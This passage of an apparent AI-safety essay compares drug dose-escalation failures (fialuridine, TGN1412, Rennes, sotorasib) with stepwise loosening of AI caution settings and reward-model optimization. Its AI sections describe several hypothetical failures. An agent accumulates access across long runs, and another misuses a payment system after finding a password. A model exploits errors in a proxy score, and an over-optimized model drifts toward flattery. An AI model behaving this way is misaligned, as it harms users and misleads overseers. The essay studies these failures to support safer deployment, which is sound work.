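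Healthy volunteers could help resolve the ambiguity because they had no virus to clear. In an Eli Lilly study in March and April 1993, enzymes rose in two of 16 volunteers after one or two small doses. Public Citizen (1993), a consumer advocacy group, accused Eli Lilly of a cover-up and argued that the company should have stopped the NIH trial at once. The Institute of Medicine replied that neither volunteer had symptoms and that earlier patients had tolerated at least ten times as much of the drug.

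### Three official verdicts

An FDA task force reported first, in November 1993. It found ten serious liver or pancreas events after the earlier trials, none of which the investigators or sponsors had blamed on the drug. They had explained each event separately, and no rule required them to add the events up. The task force wanted sponsors to presume every such event was due to the drug unless they could show otherwise.

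An NIH panel disagreed in 1994, concluding that the deaths appeared to be "an unavoidable accident", as quoted in BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU* (1994). The Institute of Medicine also found no negligence, and it rejected the task force's presumption. Seriously ill people often get worse whatever they take, so the presumption would make most approved drugs for serious diseases look dangerous. A lawyer for some of the families called the Institute's report a "whitewash", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deaths in Drug Test Called Unavoidable*.

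The Institute's argument about the enzymes is convincing, and so is the task force's argument that investigators need to add up adverse events. They can do that without attributing every event to the drug, by comparing the total with the number expected in similar untreated patients. The Institute also supported cumulative reports, but doubted that any of the proposed reforms would have changed the outcome much. Slower enrolment might have reduced the harm. If the investigators had started three patients and waited 14 weeks before adding more, about two people would probably have become severely ill instead of seven.

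### Counting patients who are partway through

Waiting like this makes trials very long. Cheung and Chappell (2000), in *Sequential designs for phase I clinical trials with late-onset toxicities*, proposed the time-to-event continual reassessment method (TITE-CRM), a version of the continual reassessment method that also uses data from patients who are still under observation. A patient who has completed a fraction w of the window without a DLT counts with weight w, and a patient who has a DLT counts in full immediately.

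van Werkhoven, Hinsley and colleagues (2020), in *Practicalities in running early-phase trials*, give the likelihood as the product, over all patients, of

(wF)^y × (1 − wF)^(1 − y)

where F is the model's DLT rate at the patient's dose, and y is 1 if the patient has had a DLT and 0 if not. A patient halfway through the window without a DLT therefore contributes 1 − F/2. This assumes that DLTs are equally likely at any time in the window, so that half of them would have appeared by then.

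Suppose six patients have taken the same dose. One has had a DLT, three have finished the window without one, and two are halfway through without one. Leaving aside the prior and the other doses, the likelihood is

F × (1 − F)³ × (1 − F/2)²

which is highest when F is about 0.20. If the investigators ignored the two unfinished patients, they would estimate 1/4, or 0.25. If they counted those two as finished, they would estimate 1/6, or 0.17. With a target of 20 percent, the choice could decide whether the next patient gets a higher dose.

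In *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, Yin, Mander and colleagues (2024) describe a pancreatic cancer trial that took 75 weeks with this method and would have taken 162 if each patient had had to finish observation first. They found 61 published trials that used the method, with a median observation window of 12 weeks. Only five reported enough detail for others to repeat the final analysis, and more than half did not report when the DLTs occurred, so nobody can check whether the weights in those trials were reasonable.

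The weights matter most when patients enrol quickly. *Practical modifications to the time-to-event continual reassessment method* warns that fast enrolment combined with late toxicity makes the method raise doses too aggressively. Twenty patients who have each completed a twentieth of the window together count as one finished patient, but they provide no information about harm that appears only near the end of the window.

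### Harm outside the window

No weighting can help when the window itself is too short. Suppose ten patients on fialuridine have each reached week eight without a severe reaction. With a four-week window, all ten count in full, and the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of severe toxicity is 26 percent. With a 24-week window, each has a weight of one third. The bound then comes from

(1 − p/3)¹⁰ = 0.05

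which gives 78 percent. The actual figure in 1993 was seven in ten, so the four-week window would have ruled out the truth. Even the longer window gives those eight weeks too much credit, because the severe reactions all came later.

A lung cancer trial had this problem despite a much longer window. The investigators were combining radiotherapy with the drug olaparib, and they switched from the 3+3 to the time-to-event method, with a one-year window, to catch late harm. *Phase I and pharmacologic study of olaparib* reports severe lung damage in five of the 28 patients between 1 and 2.8 years, with fatal lung events in 18 percent. The damage occurred at every dose level and seemed related to the radiation dose, so a lower dose of olaparib might not have prevented it. But the investigators could not count it when choosing the dose, because it appeared after the window had closed.

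Investigators can at least base the observation window on how a treatment works. For drugs that may alter DNA, the Institute of Medicine recommended at least six months of follow-up. *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* makes a similar point about drugs that act on the immune system. For one such drug, the median time before side effects appeared ranged from 5 weeks for the skin to 15 weeks for the kidneys, longer than the usual 28-day window.

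### Late harm from an AI system

Some harm from an AI system may build up as it runs. An agent that keeps notes, accounts and access rights from one task to the next might gain more access each week, until one mistake can do serious damage. Even a thousand one-hour tests would not reveal this, because the buildup happens over a long continuous run. Designers could also repeat the confusion over daily and total doses by tightening the limit on each action while letting the agent run for much longer.

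Other harm occurs only when an opportunity arises. Suppose an agent will misuse a payment system only if it finds an unprotected password, which happens about once a month. A one-month test has a 37 percent chance of including no such opportunity, and a three-month test has about a 5 percent chance. More runs do help here, because a hundred copies would together find about three passwords a day. Designers who don't know which kind of harm to expect need both many runs and some long ones.

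They should be especially careful with the time-to-event method, because they can start so many runs at once. If 3,000 runs have each completed 1 percent of the window, the method counts them as 30 finished runs, but for harm that builds up slowly, the right number is closer to zero.

A rising proxy score is ambiguous, as the liver enzymes were, because the system may be doing its job better or exploiting errors in the score. Designers would repeat the omission in the 1993 protocol if they exempted a rising score from review because they hoped to see it. They could instead decide in advance what else should improve if the success is real, and have people check a random sample of the work without seeing the score. Unlike doctors, they can also rerun the same tasks at the stricter setting. If the incidents disappear, the looser setting is a likely cause. This works less well for tasks that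 involve other people, who may not react the same way twice.

### What a waiting period can buy

A pause before the next loosening step gives designers time to find harm that appears within the pause. It also limits the damage if only a few copies run at the new setting in the meantime. If designers move every copy up at once, they expose everyone before they learn anything, much as the NIH investigators did with their first ten patients.

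van Werkhoven and colleagues suggest a simple way to decide whether a pause is worthwhile. Investigators work out the next dose twice, first as if every unfinished patient will have a DLT and then as if none will. If the answer is the same, they gain nothing by waiting. For an AI system that might cause a catastrophe, one bad outcome among the unfinished runs would change the decision, so this check will always favour waiting.

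However, on a ladder of five levels, a 24-week pause before each step up adds almost two years. Developers who update the system during a pause have to decide whether to restart it. Even if no harm appears during the pause, they learn little about harm that takes longer to appear or occurs only at the next level.

Designers also cannot count on stopping the harm once they see it. Fialuridine patients got worse after their last dose, and an AI system's faulty code or leaked passwords would remain after designers returned the system to a stricter setting. Designers would need to keep looking for harm after tightening the system as well as after loosening it.

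Designers might be able to make late harm appear sooner. Xu, Nishimura and colleagues (2014), in *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice*, gave the drug to mice whose livers consisted mostly of human cells. At a very high dose, these mice were visibly ill within three days, while ordinary mice tolerated the same dose for two weeks. At a lower dose, ten times the human one, the mice with human liver cells showed liver damage within two weeks. A sandbox that packs months of work and temptation into a few days might also reveal an AI system's late harms sooner. But the high dose did not reveal the harm in ordinary mice, so the sandbox would also have to contain whatever causes the harm in real use, and designers may not know what that is.

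## TGN1412 and BIA 10-2474: the first dose and the size of each step

Dozens of people had taken fialuridine before it killed anyone. In London in 2006, investigators set the first human dose of a drug called TGN1412 too high, and the six healthy men who took it became critically ill. In Rennes in 2016, investigators raised the dose of a drug called BIA 10-2474 too far and too fast. It killed one healthy volunteer and made four others ill, after 13 earlier groups had taken it without serious harm. Animals had tolerated far higher doses of both drugs.

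### A low dose with nearly the full effect

TGN1412 is an antibody that activates T cells, a type of white blood cell, by binding to a receptor on their surface called CD28. On 13 March 2006, six men received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and two received a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006) report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* that severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after the infusion, as the men's immune systems released large amounts of inflammatory chemicals. Within 16 hours all six were in intensive care with damaged lungs and failing kidneys, but they all survived.

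The dose had looked cautious because macaques had tolerated up to 50 milligrams per kilogram, 500 times as much, according to *TGN1412*, a history of the drug. Macaques had also seemed to be the right animals for testing it. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* describes a later comparison of CD28 in 25 monkeys and in people. The outer part of the receptor was identical, and the antibody bound to both monkey and human T cells, but the monkey cells did not respond. Researchers have since attributed this to differences in how monkeys and people express CD28. *Living in LALA land*, a 2024 review, adds that they probably underestimated the role of a second group of receptors, which bind the antibody's other end.

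The margin of 500 was also much smaller than it sounded. *First in human dose calculation of a single-chain bispecific antibody targeting glioma* cites later analyses which found that the dose had filled about 90 percent of the men's CD28 receptors. For antibodies that activate their target, a safe first dose typically fills far less than 10 percent. In the simplest model of binding, the share of receptors filled is

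C / (C + K)

where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration that fills half of them. At 90 percent, C is nine times K. If concentration is proportional to dose, the other rows follow:

| Dose (mg per kg) | Concentration | Receptors filled |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (highest macaque dose) | 4,500 K | 99.98% |
| 0.1 (first human dose) | 9 K | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0.09 K | 8% |
| 0.00002 | 0.0018 K | 0.2% |

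Dividing the macaque dose by 500 therefore reduced the share of filled receptors by only a tenth. The investigators would have had to divide it by about 50,000 to fill less than 10 percent of the receptors.

The developer had foreseen this kind of reaction. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) quotes an immunologist's letter, on the developer's notepaper, that rated the risk as low and promised close monitoring. But all six men received TGN1412 within about an hour, so the first symptoms appeared too late to protect most of the others. The laboratory analysed the men's blood eight hours after the infusions.

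### Starting from the smallest expected effect

After the London trial, drug developers began to set the first dose of high-risk drugs from the smallest biological effect they expected in people, instead of from the largest dose that animals had tolerated. For example, the glioma paper calculated a starting dose expected to fill 0.17 percent of receptors, about a thousand times lower than the dose its animal data would have given with a safety factor of ten.

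The Royal Statistical Society also asked investigators to justify the interval between volunteers and the size of each step, and to state how long laboratory results would take. European guidance now said that one person should usually receive the first dose alone. In *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474*, Bird, Bailey and colleagues complain that consultation had weakened an earlier draft of the guidance, which required investigators to treat volunteers one after another in every group.

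To follow the same rule, AI designers need a counterpart to receptor occupancy, a measure of how much of the possible change in behaviour a setting has already produced. For a quantilizer, this can be the share of the base policy's normal behaviour that it rules out. At q = 0.1 that share is 90 percent, so a team that starts there is in the same position as the London investigators, even if it eventually plans to reach q = 0.0002. A start equivalent to 0.17 percent occupancy would be about q = 0.998.

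For other caution settings, designers could run the base policy and the looser system on the same recorded situations, without carrying out any actions, and count how often their choices differ. A setting at which they differ in 90 percent of cases isn't low, even if its number is small. The first live setting should be one at which they rarely differ.

A small count limits how often the system does something new, but not how much harm each new action can do. TurnTrout's agent can go straight from doing nothing to carrying out a complete plan, and he warned that even the first setting may be too loose. Designers would need to examine the choices that differ as well as count them.

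### Simulations that resemble the real world

A simulated environment can mislead designers as the macaque tests misled the London investigators. It may reproduce an agent's tools and messages exactly but leave out how people and other software would respond. For example, a simulated customer might never pay a false invoice from an agent, while a real company could pay it and set off further payments and legal disputes. Running the simulation 500 times more often would not reveal this risk, because every run would leave out the same responses.

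More kinds of simulation would help only if they didn't share the same gap. The developers of BIA 10-2474 tested it for toxicity in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys, and none of these tests gave a clear warning of the brain damage that followed in people. Some hints look stronger in hindsight. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, a 2026 review, notes unsteadiness and weakness in animals even below toxic doses. But animals on very high doses often show some damage, so investigators can almost always find a "warning" after an accident.

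The Royal Statistical Society recommended that developers of biological drugs also test them on human cells in the laboratory. AI designers could similarly test an agent against parts of the real environment, such as a working copy of the payment system with no money in it, or people who have agreed to act as customers. They should also compare the first live results with what the simulation predicted. If the system's behaviour changes much more than expected, they can no longer trust the remaining planned steps.

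### Two ladders in Rennes

The Rennes investigators had results of this kind but did not use them. BIA 10-2474 blocks an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a natural signalling chemical in the brain. The Portuguese company Bial hoped to use it mainly to treat pain and hired a research firm, Biotrial, to run the trial. After the accident, the French medicines regulator, ANSM, commissioned the *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee (TSSC)* (2016), which sets out the two dose ladders. Each group had six people on the drug and two on a placebo.

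| Level | Single dose (mg) | Increase | Daily dose for ten days (mg) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | | 2.5 | |
| 2 | 1.25 | 5 times | 5 | 2 times |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2 times | 10 | 2 times |
| 4 | 5 | 2 times | 20 | 2 times |
| 5 | 10 | 2 times | 50 | 2.5 times |
| 6 | 20 | 2 times | 100 (never given) | 2 times |
| 7 | 40 | 2 times | | |
| 8 | 100 | 2.5 times | | |

The first dose was 0.25 milligrams, which was 1/400 of the human equivalent of the highest dose that had not harmed rats (100 milligrams). The committee called this choice careful, but the dose blocked about half of the enzyme's activity, so by the standard adopted after London it was far above the smallest dose expected to have an effect. The investigators could use the older method because BIA 10-2474 did not meet the official criteria for a high-risk drug.

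The committee calculated from animal data that 10 to 40 milligrams should block the enzyme completely. In the volunteers, 5 milligrams was almost enough. The committee thought the investigators should have revised their plan at this point, but the investigators went on to a single dose of 100 milligrams. Rocha, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Safety, Tolerability, and Pharmacokinetics of FAAH Inhibitor BIA 10-2474*, give Bial's own account of the trial. They report technical problems with the enzyme measurements, but their anandamide figures also show that the extra drug achieved little, since 20 times the dose raised volunteers' total exposure to anandamide by only about 70 percent.

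### The step from 20 to 50 milligrams

On 6 January 2016, six volunteers began taking 50 milligrams a day. According to ANSM's *Chronology of the evaluation and performance of the clinical trial* (2016), one of them fell ill on the fifth day and went to hospital that evening. The next morning, staff gave the other volunteers their sixth dose without waiting for the results of his brain scan. The sick volunteer fell into a coma that day, and Bial and Biotrial stopped the trial. He died on 17 January. Four others developed neurological symptoms, and two of them still had symptoms when they left hospital.

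ANSM's committee concluded that the dose had risen too abruptly near the top of the range, where "common sense" would call for smaller steps. The investigators had also raised it before they had blood results showing how the 20-milligram group processed the drug. Their latest results came from the 10-milligram group. The committee thought the drug had probably built up in the brain over several days and bound to structures other than its target. Once the target enzyme is fully blocked, a larger dose has no further effect on it but can still affect other enzymes. BIA 10-2474 was also not very selective. It began to block other enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration needed to block its target, compared with about 14,000 times for a similar drug from Pfizer.

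BioCentury's *Team describes off-target effects of Bial's FAAH inhibitor* (2017) reports laboratory support for part of this explanation. BIA 10-2474 blocked several fat-processing enzymes that another drug of the same type did not. Rocha and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that these effects caused the injuries. They also deny that the drug built up much or that its concentration rose faster than the dose, and conclude that the harm remains "fundamentally unexplained". All eight authors had worked for Bial or received consulting fees from it, and legal proceedings were pending. But they published concentrations for every group, which the committee had not.

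Their figures make the accident harder to explain. Bird and colleagues argue that repeated doses should not produce a higher concentration than single doses have already tested. Rocha and colleagues give the drug a half-life of up to about ten hours, so 19 percent of each dose would remain a day later. The amount in the body just after a daily dose of 50 milligrams would then settle at

50 / (1 − 0.19) ≈ 62 milligrams.

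That is well below the single dose of 100 milligrams, which had harmed no one. The committee disagreed, because concentrations in some volunteers were still rising on the fifth and sixth days. If the sponsor's figures are right, the last dose increase was fatal even though it passed a sensible check. Both sides agree that by the fifth day these volunteers had swallowed more of the drug than anyone before them, 250 milligrams compared with at most 200.

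### Six weaknesses in the plan

Bird and colleagues compared the approved protocol with what the investigators did, and raised six issues:

- **Choice of dose.** The protocol named no doses for the repeated-dose part, and no official account gives the reasons for choosing 50 milligrams.
- **Blood results.** The protocol required the investigators to consider available results from earlier groups, but set no date for receiving them.
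- **Spacing.** Only the very first group had two people go a day ahead of the rest. In later groups, volunteers took the drug ten minutes apart, the same interval as in London.
- **Stopping rules.** The guideline for stopping required the same severe reaction in at least four people, or certain abnormal test results in at least six. Only six people in each group took the drug.
- **Safety committee.** Its members did not have to be independent. They decided that repeated blurred vision in two volunteers on 10 milligrams had nothing to do with the drug.
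- **Combined approval.** One approval covered both ladders, so regulators did not review the single-dose results before repeated dosing began.

The stopping rule was weak. If a dose causes the same severe reaction in half of all people, the chance of seeing it in at least four of six is 22/64, about 34 percent. The 3+3 design would stop at such a dose 83 percent of the time. The safety committee could stop earlier, but the rule gave it little reason to do so.

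AI developers could easily repeat the sixth mistake. A team with permission to test an agent on single tasks might treat that as permission to run the agent continuously. Continuous running should require a separate decision, made after the single-task results are available.

### Why steps should shrink

A simple argument from probability also supports the French committee's appeal to common sense. Suppose investigators have found 2.5 milligrams a day harmless and believe serious harm begins somewhere between that dose and 100 milligrams. Each further dose that proves harmless narrows the range where the threshold could be, so the next step becomes more likely to cross it. The table gives that chance in two cases, one where the threshold is equally likely to be at any dose in the range and one where it is equally likely to fall within any doubling of the dose.

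| Step in daily dose (mg) | Chance of crossing, any dose equally likely | Chance of crossing, any doubling equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 5 | 3% | 19% |
| 5 to 10 | 5% | 23% |
| 10 to 20 | 11% | 30% |
| 20 to 50 | 38% | 57% |

The last step was by far the riskiest in both cases. To keep the risk the same as in the previous step, the investigators would have raised the dose from 20 milligrams to about 29 in the first case and about 32 in the second.

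This argument depends on the belief that there is a threshold for harm within the range of doses investigators might use. Investigators who think the drug may be harmless throughout that range can take clean results as support for their view. The sponsor can also fairly object that the single dose had risen from 40 to 100 milligrams, by the same factor of 2.5, and no one was hurt. But one harmless increase is weak evidence that the next will be harmless.

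Designers who are loosening an AI system with a flawed proxy objective should usually expect a threshold somewhere. How large each step is depends on the scale they use to measure it. For a quantilizer, Taylor's ceiling on expected harm is 1/q times the base policy's expected harm. If designers start at q = 1 and halve it each time, the ceiling rises from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the base policy's expected harm, so the last step adds eight times as much as the first. If they use q = 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 instead, each step adds the same amount, but reaching q = 1/16 this way takes 15 steps instead of four.

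Smaller steps don't guarantee a warning. In Rennes, people on 20 milligrams a day had only mild complaints, and the committee compared the harm at 50 milligrams to something suddenly giving way. If an AI system's behaviour changes as abruptly, designers will still discover the threshold by crossing it. But smaller steps will take them less far past it, which matters if the harm gets worse with each further step.

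### Spacing and stopping

In London, a two-hour wait after the first man on the drug would probably have spared the other five, because all six had symptoms within 95 minutes. In Rennes, a 24-hour wait would have achieved nothing because, as Rocha and colleagues point out, the first symptoms in the last group appeared five to seven days after the first dose. But if one volunteer had taken the full ten-day course before the others started, the investigators might have harmed one person instead of five. Doing this at all five repeated-dose levels would have added about 50 days.

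AI designers who try a new setting on one copy first can learn more from it than doctors learn from one volunteer, because the other copies share its flaws. Bird and colleagues warn that when people react very differently, one early volunteer per group may not be enough. For AI, the variation is mostly in the situations the copies face, so designers should decide how many tasks the first copy must complete as well as how long it must run.

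Designers also need to decide what to do when something goes wrong and nobody yet knows why. Biotrial initially did not think that the drug had made the first volunteer ill, so dosing continued. It should have presumed that the drug was to blame and paused until it could rule that out. The Institute of Medicine rejected a similar presumption for fialuridine, but the patients in those trials were already ill, whereas healthy adults in a closely supervised trial very rarely end up in hospital with sudden neurological symptoms. The same distinction applies to AI. If a system often produces faulty code, designers should compare the fault rate with the usual one rather than stop everything over one more fault. If an agent transfers money without permission for the first time, they should pause every copy at the new setting while they investigate.

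A pause might not have saved the volunteers in Rennes, since they had already taken five of their six doses and one other person reportedly had symptoms by then. But it would have inconvenienced Biotrial very little. AI designers can usually pause with even less inconvenience, provided they have made sure beforehand that stopping an agent halfway through a task is safe.

### A ceiling set by need

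The Rennes volunteers took daily doses of up to ten times the amount that almost completely blocked the enzyme. Nobody was seriously hurt at 20 milligrams a day, so any ceiling between 5 and 20 would have prevented the death. But according to a press report cited by Bird and colleagues, the volunteer who died had told his partner that the team raised his group's dose from 40 to 50 milligrams because it expected too little effect at 40.

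Bial's defence is that other companies had gone further. Rocha and colleagues note that volunteers had safely taken one similar drug at ten times the dose needed to block the enzyme, and another at 133 times. This is good evidence that blocking the enzyme is safe, but much weaker evidence about large doses of BIA 10-2474, because the drug with the 133-fold margin was Pfizer's, which was far more selective.

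Unlike cancer patients, healthy volunteers get no treatment from a higher dose, and Bird and colleagues consider it unwise to look for the highest dose they can tolerate. AI designers usually don't need to find how far a system can safely be loosened either. They could decide before the first step how well the system has to perform, and stop loosening it once it performs that well. In the SafeLife experiments, a team that wanted 95 percent of the available reward would have stopped at a penalty weight of 0.1 instead of removing the penalty. Designers can revise the target later, but they should have to show that they need better performance, because a lack of incidents so far is no reason to want a looser system.

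## Sotorasib and over-optimized reward models: when a higher level stops helping

Cancer trials look for the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) on the assumption that a larger dose helps more patients as well as harming more of them. With newer cancer drugs, the benefit can level off while the side effects keep rising, so patients on the MTD suffer more without being helped more. The problem is worse for language models trained to score well on a flawed reward model, because their real performance can fall as designers loosen the limit on training.

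### How targeted drugs changed the reasoning

Eglovitch (2024), in *FDA finalizes guidance on dose optimization studies for cancer drugs*, explains that seeking the MTD suited older chemotherapy drugs, which poison cells and are not very selective. A targeted drug blocks a particular molecule, and once it has blocked nearly all of that molecule, a higher dose adds little, as with the drug in Rennes. *Hepatotoxicity of new-generation ALK inhibitors versus crizotinib* describes a shallower dose-response curve for targeted drugs than for chemotherapy. Patients also take targeted drugs for long periods, so side effects that are bearable for a few weeks may lead them to skip doses.

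Amgen's sotorasib targets lung cancers with a particular mutation. *Dose Optimization in Oncology Drug Development* describes its Phase I trial, which enrolled 129 patients and had four planned doses from 180 to 960 milligrams a day. No patient had a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT). The next trial used 960 milligrams, although there was no sign that higher doses worked better. A rule that counts only DLTs gave the investigators no reason to choose a lower dose.

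According to *Improving the Dosing Schedules of Targeted Anticancer Agents*, FDA data showed that patients absorbed about as much sotorasib from 180 milligrams as from 960. Strohbehn, Lichter and Ratain, in *Sotorasib, the Poster Child for Project Optimus*, argue that the rest of the higher dose causes side effects as it passes through the gut.

### 960 milligrams or 240

The FDA approved sotorasib at 960 milligrams in May 2021 on condition that Amgen compare it with a lower dose. Amgen had already agreed to this during the review and chose 240 milligrams, as The ASCO Post's *Updated Information on Sotorasib Dose-Comparison Study* reported. Hochmair, Vermaelen and colleagues (2023), in *Sotorasib 960 mg versus 240 mg in pretreated KRAS G12C advanced NSCLC*, gave the results:

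| | 960 mg | 240 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 104 | 105 |
| Tumour responded | 32.7% | 24.8% |
| Median time until the cancer grew or the patient died | 5.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Median survival | 13.0 months | 11.7 months |
| Severe side effects from the drug | 35.6% | 19.2% |
| Interrupted or reduced treatment | 39.4% | 22.1% |
| Diarrhoea from the drug | 35.6% | 21.2% |

For every 100 patients, about 8 more responded at the higher dose than at the lower one, and 16 more had severe side effects. The increase in side effects is unlikely to be due to chance, but the increase in responses might be, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 percentage points in favour of the lower dose to 20 in favour of the higher one.

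Hochmair and colleagues, whose study Amgen funded, concluded that 960 milligrams had improved survival and offered the better balance of benefit and risk. Amgen's *LUMAKRAS® (sotorasib) Dose Comparison Study Results* took the same view, citing a colorectal cancer trial in which the higher dose also did somewhat better. Strohbehn and colleagues concluded that doctors should prescribe 240 milligrams. They also pointed out that the higher dose, with a list price of just over $21,000 a month, earns Amgen more.

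Both sides overstate their case. The survival figures are compatible with no difference, so the trial did not show an improvement. Strohbehn and colleagues say that 960 milligrams cannot work better than 240 because it puts no more drug in the blood, but the peak level was 22 percent lower at 240. Absorption had nearly, but not completely, levelled off.

The trial was also too small to settle whether the higher dose worked better. If the observed response rates were the true ones, a trial would need about 510 patients per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Amgen (2023) announced in December that the FDA considered the comparison complete and that the dose would stay at 960 milligrams. Strohbehn and colleagues suggest that the agency may have lacked the authority to change it at that stage. If Amgen had needed to prove that 960 milligrams worked better before selling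 it, the same results would have left patients on 240 milligrams.

### Looking for the best dose

In 2021 the FDA started Project Optimus to shift cancer drug development toward finding the best dose rather than the highest tolerable one. *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (FDA, 2024) is the resulting guidance. The agency wants companies to find the best dose before approval because waiting could expose many patients to a poorly tolerated or less effective one, as it explained when announcing the guidance (FDA, 2024).

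According to Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*, the FDA recommends that companies compare several doses, preferably by assigning patients to them at random. It also recommends that they measure how much drug reaches the blood, count milder and later side effects as well as DLTs, and reconsider the dose when they use the drug for a new disease. Mukherjee (2026), in *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*, stresses that the guidance is not binding.

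*Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* reports that the share of early cancer trial protocols with a formal plan for optimizing the dose rose from under 20 percent in 2021 to a majority by 2024. Statistical methods lag behind this change in practice. Riviere and colleagues reviewed 491 new trial designs published between 1990 and September 2025 and found that 59.3 percent based the choice of dose on toxicity alone. Only four designs used patients' own reports of how they felt. Mukherjee adds that the FDA's January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian methods still gives most of its practical detail to designs for finding the MTD.

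The designs that do consider benefit fall into two groups. Some choose the most effective dose among those that are safe enough, while others weigh benefit against harm. The choice matters for sotorasib. A team that considered severe side effects in 35.6 percent of patients acceptable would choose 960 milligrams under the first approach. Under the second, it might score each dose as

response rate − w × rate of severe side effects,

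where w is how bad a severe side effect is compared with how good a response is. The two doses score equally when w is 7.9/16.4, or about 0.48. Taking the observed rates at face value, anyone who thinks a severe side effect is at least half as bad as a response is good should prefer 240. AI designers who loosen a system to make it more useful have to make the same kind of judgement, though they often leave it unstated.

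### A reward that rises and then falls

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that learns from human ratings to score answers. Its score is the proxy objective, and the KL budget limits how far training may go to raise that score. Measuring how real quality changes as this budget grows would take a huge number of human ratings.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers, optimized language models against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. As the language models moved further from their starting behaviour, the gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score generally kept rising.

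Their simplest method was best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The KL divergence is then ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the gold score follows the curve

R = d(a − bd),

where a reflects how quickly the score rises at first and b how strongly over-optimization pulls it down. The slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example:

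| d | KL divergence | Answers to choose from (n) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 25 | 0.94 |
| 2 (the peak) | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Sotorasib's benefit levelled off, whereas here the benefit disappears. At d = 4 the model is no better than when it started, although its proxy score may be the highest yet. The curve is also quite flat near its peak, so designers lose little by stopping early. Under this formula, they can always get 90 percent of the maximum benefit with less than half of the KL divergence at the peak.

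Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Few dose-finding trials could support a prediction that far beyond the doses tested. But the numbers a and b depend on the proxy, and designers need a trustworthy score to estimate them. The researchers had one only because they defined the gold model's score as the truth.

A KL budget that is safe for one method is also a poor guide to what is safe for another. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself, used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and its curve had a slightly different shape. Penalizing divergence during reinforcement learning worked much like stopping training early. It did not give a better gold score at any given divergence, though the researchers warn that this result might depend on their training settings.

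### Why the real reward falls

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) explains the fall by splitting the proxy into a part that tracks real quality and a part that tracks something else raters happened to reward. Suppose the proxy gives equal weight to how acceptable an answer really is and how flattering it is:

| Kind of answer | Share at the start | Real acceptability | Flattery | Proxy score |
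|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 45% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Good | 50% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Flattering | 5% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

At the start, the proxy looks reliable, because 95 percent of answers are poor or good and it ranks those correctly. If designers maximize reward − λ·KL, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(proxy/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Lowering λ then has this effect:

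| λ | Good answers | Flattering answers | Average proxy score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 5% | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 66% | 10% | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 73% | 20% | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 42% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 0.05 | 15% | 85% | 0.72 | 0.56 |

Training first replaces poor answers with good ones, as the designers wanted. Once few poor answers are left, the proxy can rise further only if flattery replaces good answers. Someone who watched only the proxy would see steady progress from the top of the table to the bottom.

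### What later work has added

Some newer training methods learn directly from human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimize too. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also described how often GPT-4, another language model, preferred the trained model's answers. Correcting for the trained model's tendency to write longer answers did not solve the problem.

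The peak also depends on how much the proxy has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where K is the KL budget and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Once K exceeds log M, a larger budget cannot raise this limit, and designers risk over-optimizing. They tested the dependence on M with proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. The formula fitted the peak scores well, though for the smallest proxies a curve based on log M fitted almost equally well.

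Designers can use this result to plan a ladder of KL budgets. Each increase of 1 requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would justify roughly doubling the budget, but the formula predicts a gain only about 1.4 times as large. A developer who has reached the largest budget the existing ratings support therefore needs new ratings to justify a looser one, even if the last step went smoothly.

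Gao and colleagues point out that moving in steps also lets designers collect fresh ratings at each level and retrain the proxy before they continue. Under some simplifying assumptions, their formula for reinforcement learning predicts a higher final gold score when designers divide the same total distance into more rounds, though they did not test this. In the flattery example, raters who saw more flattering answers at λ = 0.2 could mark them down before the designers went to 0.1, if they did not enjoy the flattery.

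### Rare errors that a small budget allows

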